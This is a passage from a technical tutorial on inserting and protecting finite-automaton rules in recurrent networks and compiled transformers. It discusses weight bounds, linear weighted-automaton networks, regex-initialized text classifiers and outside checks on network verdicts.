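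In the example automaton, staying within such a region requires limiting the free weights as well as freezing the 21 rule weights, because a free weight such as W_200 can still cancel a frozen one. With H = 12, the stability condition holds as long as every free weight stays between −0.72 and +0.72 and the biases stay at −6. After each training step, the program can move any free weight that has left this range back to its edge.

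This protects the automaton completely, but the network can then learn nothing useful. If the transition from q2 on a 0 were missing, training could not add it, because W_320 would have to exceed 6. The researcher can exempt the weights for that state and symbol and let them range between −12 and +12. The other seven transitions stay safe as long as the network enters them from a clean state, with one neuron high and the others low. But nothing guarantees that the learned transition ends in a clean state, so the protection may fail after the network uses that transition.

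A designer can also restrict the kind of machine that training can produce without specifying its transitions. Frasconi and colleagues did this in 1996 with a layer of neurons that each respond to one combination of state and symbol. The state neurons compute an "or" of these signals. The designer can fix the first layer and train only its connections to the state neurons, while an extra penalty pushes the state neurons toward 0 or 1.

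They used this network to learn automata from examples without giving it any transition rules. The approach suits someone who knows the answer is a finite automaton but not which one, because the finite-state form is built in and the rules are learned entirely from the examples. It also makes extraction easier because each state occupies a very small region of the network's state space.

### Networks that are weighted automata

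Later work removed the sigmoid function and obtained a much closer match between networks and automata. A linear second-order network computes

S_i(t+1) = Σ_jk W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t)

With one-hot inputs, each symbol selects one matrix of weights, and the network multiplies its state vector by that matrix. A weighted automaton works in exactly the same way. It gives each transition a number, multiplies the numbers along each path and adds up the products.

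Such a network needs only three neurons to recognize the strings without 000. The state vector starts at (1, 0, 0). Reading a 0 moves the value 1 from the first neuron to the second, or from the second to the third, and removes it if it is in the third. Reading a 1 moves the value from any neuron to the first. The output is the sum of the three neurons, which is 1 as long as the string contains no 000. After 000 all three neurons are at 0, and they stay there because multiplying zero by any weight gives zero, so the network needs no neuron for q4.

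A linear network also passes errors back without weakening them. Suppose again that the inserted rule sends the automaton from q3 to q1 on a 0. The string 0001 then gives the output 1 instead of 0, and the output changes by one unit for each unit of change in the wrong weight, W_130. In the sigmoid network with H = 12, it changed by only 0.00008. But training on this string also changes the three correct weights along its path by the same amount as the wrong one, so training on other strings is still needed to restore them.

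Linear networks make rules easy to revise, but nothing in them restores a state that has drifted, so they need another safeguard for long strings. If training leaves the weight for "in q1, on 1, stay in q1" at 0.98 instead of 1, each 1 multiplies the output by 0.98. After 35 of them the output is 0.49, and with a threshold of 0.5 the network wrongly rejects a string that contains no 0. A weight of 1.02 would instead double the output over the same string.

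In *Cold-Start and Interpretability* (2020), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues built on this kind of correspondence to classify text. They began with regular expressions, patterns such as "any words, then 'how many', then any words". A standard procedure turns each pattern into an automaton, whose transitions become the weights of a recurrent network. The network can therefore classify text before anyone has labeled examples. Training on labeled text can then change the weights.

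With one matrix per word, such a network would need 25 million weights for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an automaton with 50 states. Jiang and colleagues therefore factor the whole block of weights into smaller tables, which reduces the total to about one million if they use 100 components. The factored form also lets the network use word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, so a pattern can extend to words that its author did not mention.

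They reported that their networks clearly outperformed earlier neural methods with few or no labeled examples, and remained competitive with many. This resembles KBANN's results on DNA, where rules helped most with small training sets. They could also often convert the trained networks back into regular expressions. The approach suits a new text classifier when someone can write patterns immediately but labeled examples will arrive later.

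The starting automaton can also come from data instead of a person. In 2019, Rabusseau, Li and Precup showed that linear second-order networks and weighted automata can express the same functions, and gave a method for estimating such a network directly from examples. The idea is to arrange the outputs in a table, with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns. For the strings without 000, part of the table is:

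| Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: 0 | Ending: 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and the last contains only zeros. The table therefore has rank 3, which is the number of neurons the linear network needs. Factoring a sufficiently large table gives the network's weights. With noisy or incomplete data, these weights are only estimates, but gradient descent can start from them and improve them.

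Starting from an estimated automaton avoids the long search from small random weights, but it does not replace inserting known rules. The factorization does not fix the choice of coordinates, so a state of the original automaton may correspond to a mixture of all three neurons. A researcher could then no longer identify W_430 as the weight that encodes one particular transition. This start suits someone who has enough data to estimate the automaton and no rules to preserve.

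### Programs compiled into transformers

Compilers can now write programs into the weights of transformers, much as Omlin and Giles's algorithm writes rules into the weights of recurrent networks. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles programs written in a small language called RASP. It was built mainly to produce networks whose internal algorithm is known, so that researchers could test interpretability tools on them. ALTA (Shaw et al., 2024) can also express loops. Shaw and colleagues used it to study why training may fail to find an algorithm that a transformer can represent, and they tried training on the intermediate steps of a compiled program as well as on its answers.

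Training could start from a compiled transformer, just as it can start from an encoded automaton. As with inserted rules, correct answers after training would not show that the network still used the compiled algorithm. An experimenter would have to check whether the same parts of the network still carried the program's intermediate results, and compare the network with others that did not start from compiled weights.

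### Rules that may change and rules that must hold

The methods differ most when a rule and the examples disagree. Rules from a textbook or an expert's partial recollection may well be wrong, and freezing them would make their errors permanent. Encoding them as starting weights of moderate strength is sensible, especially if examples are few and someone will inspect the result. Training can correct such errors, as in Omlin and Giles's experiments on rule revision, though not always, as the seven failures in Towell and Shavlik's artificial problem show.

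Many rule sets mix doubtful claims with definitions. In the splice-junction task, Towell and Shavlik fixed the neurons that only defined a symbol, such as Y for "C or T", and let training revise the rules that used those symbols. Fixing these neurons has no drawback, because examples cannot disprove a definition. It also prevents training from changing what Y means while the extracted rules still use that name.

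A rule that must hold in every case needs stronger protection, and an outside check is usually the simplest. Suppose a system must never accept a string that contains 000. A program can run the four-state automaton beside the network and replace the network's verdict with "reject" whenever the automaton is in q4. This takes one table lookup per symbol. The guarantee holds for any rule strength, training data, string length or network architecture.

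The check does not make the network itself obey the rule. If training uses only the corrected verdict, strings with 000 produce no error and therefore no gradient, so the network may learn to accept them. The check would hide this fault until someone removed the check or copied the network into another system. Training the network on its own verdicts avoids part of this problem, and the number of times the check intervenes then shows how well the network has learned the rule.

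An outside check on the network's verdict can prevent a forbidden one, but it cannot ensure that S_3 represents "two trailing 0s" or that the network reaches its verdict through the intended states. If the internal transition matters, for instance because other parts of a system read the state neurons, the weights need to stay in a region that guarantees that transition.

Any rule that training can't change has to be right from the start. Suppose the true language forbids four 0s in a row but the fixed automaton forbids three. The system would wrongly reject 269 of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten, no matter how many correctly labeled examples it was trained on. The researcher should therefore run the automaton on the labeled strings and settle every disagreement before training.
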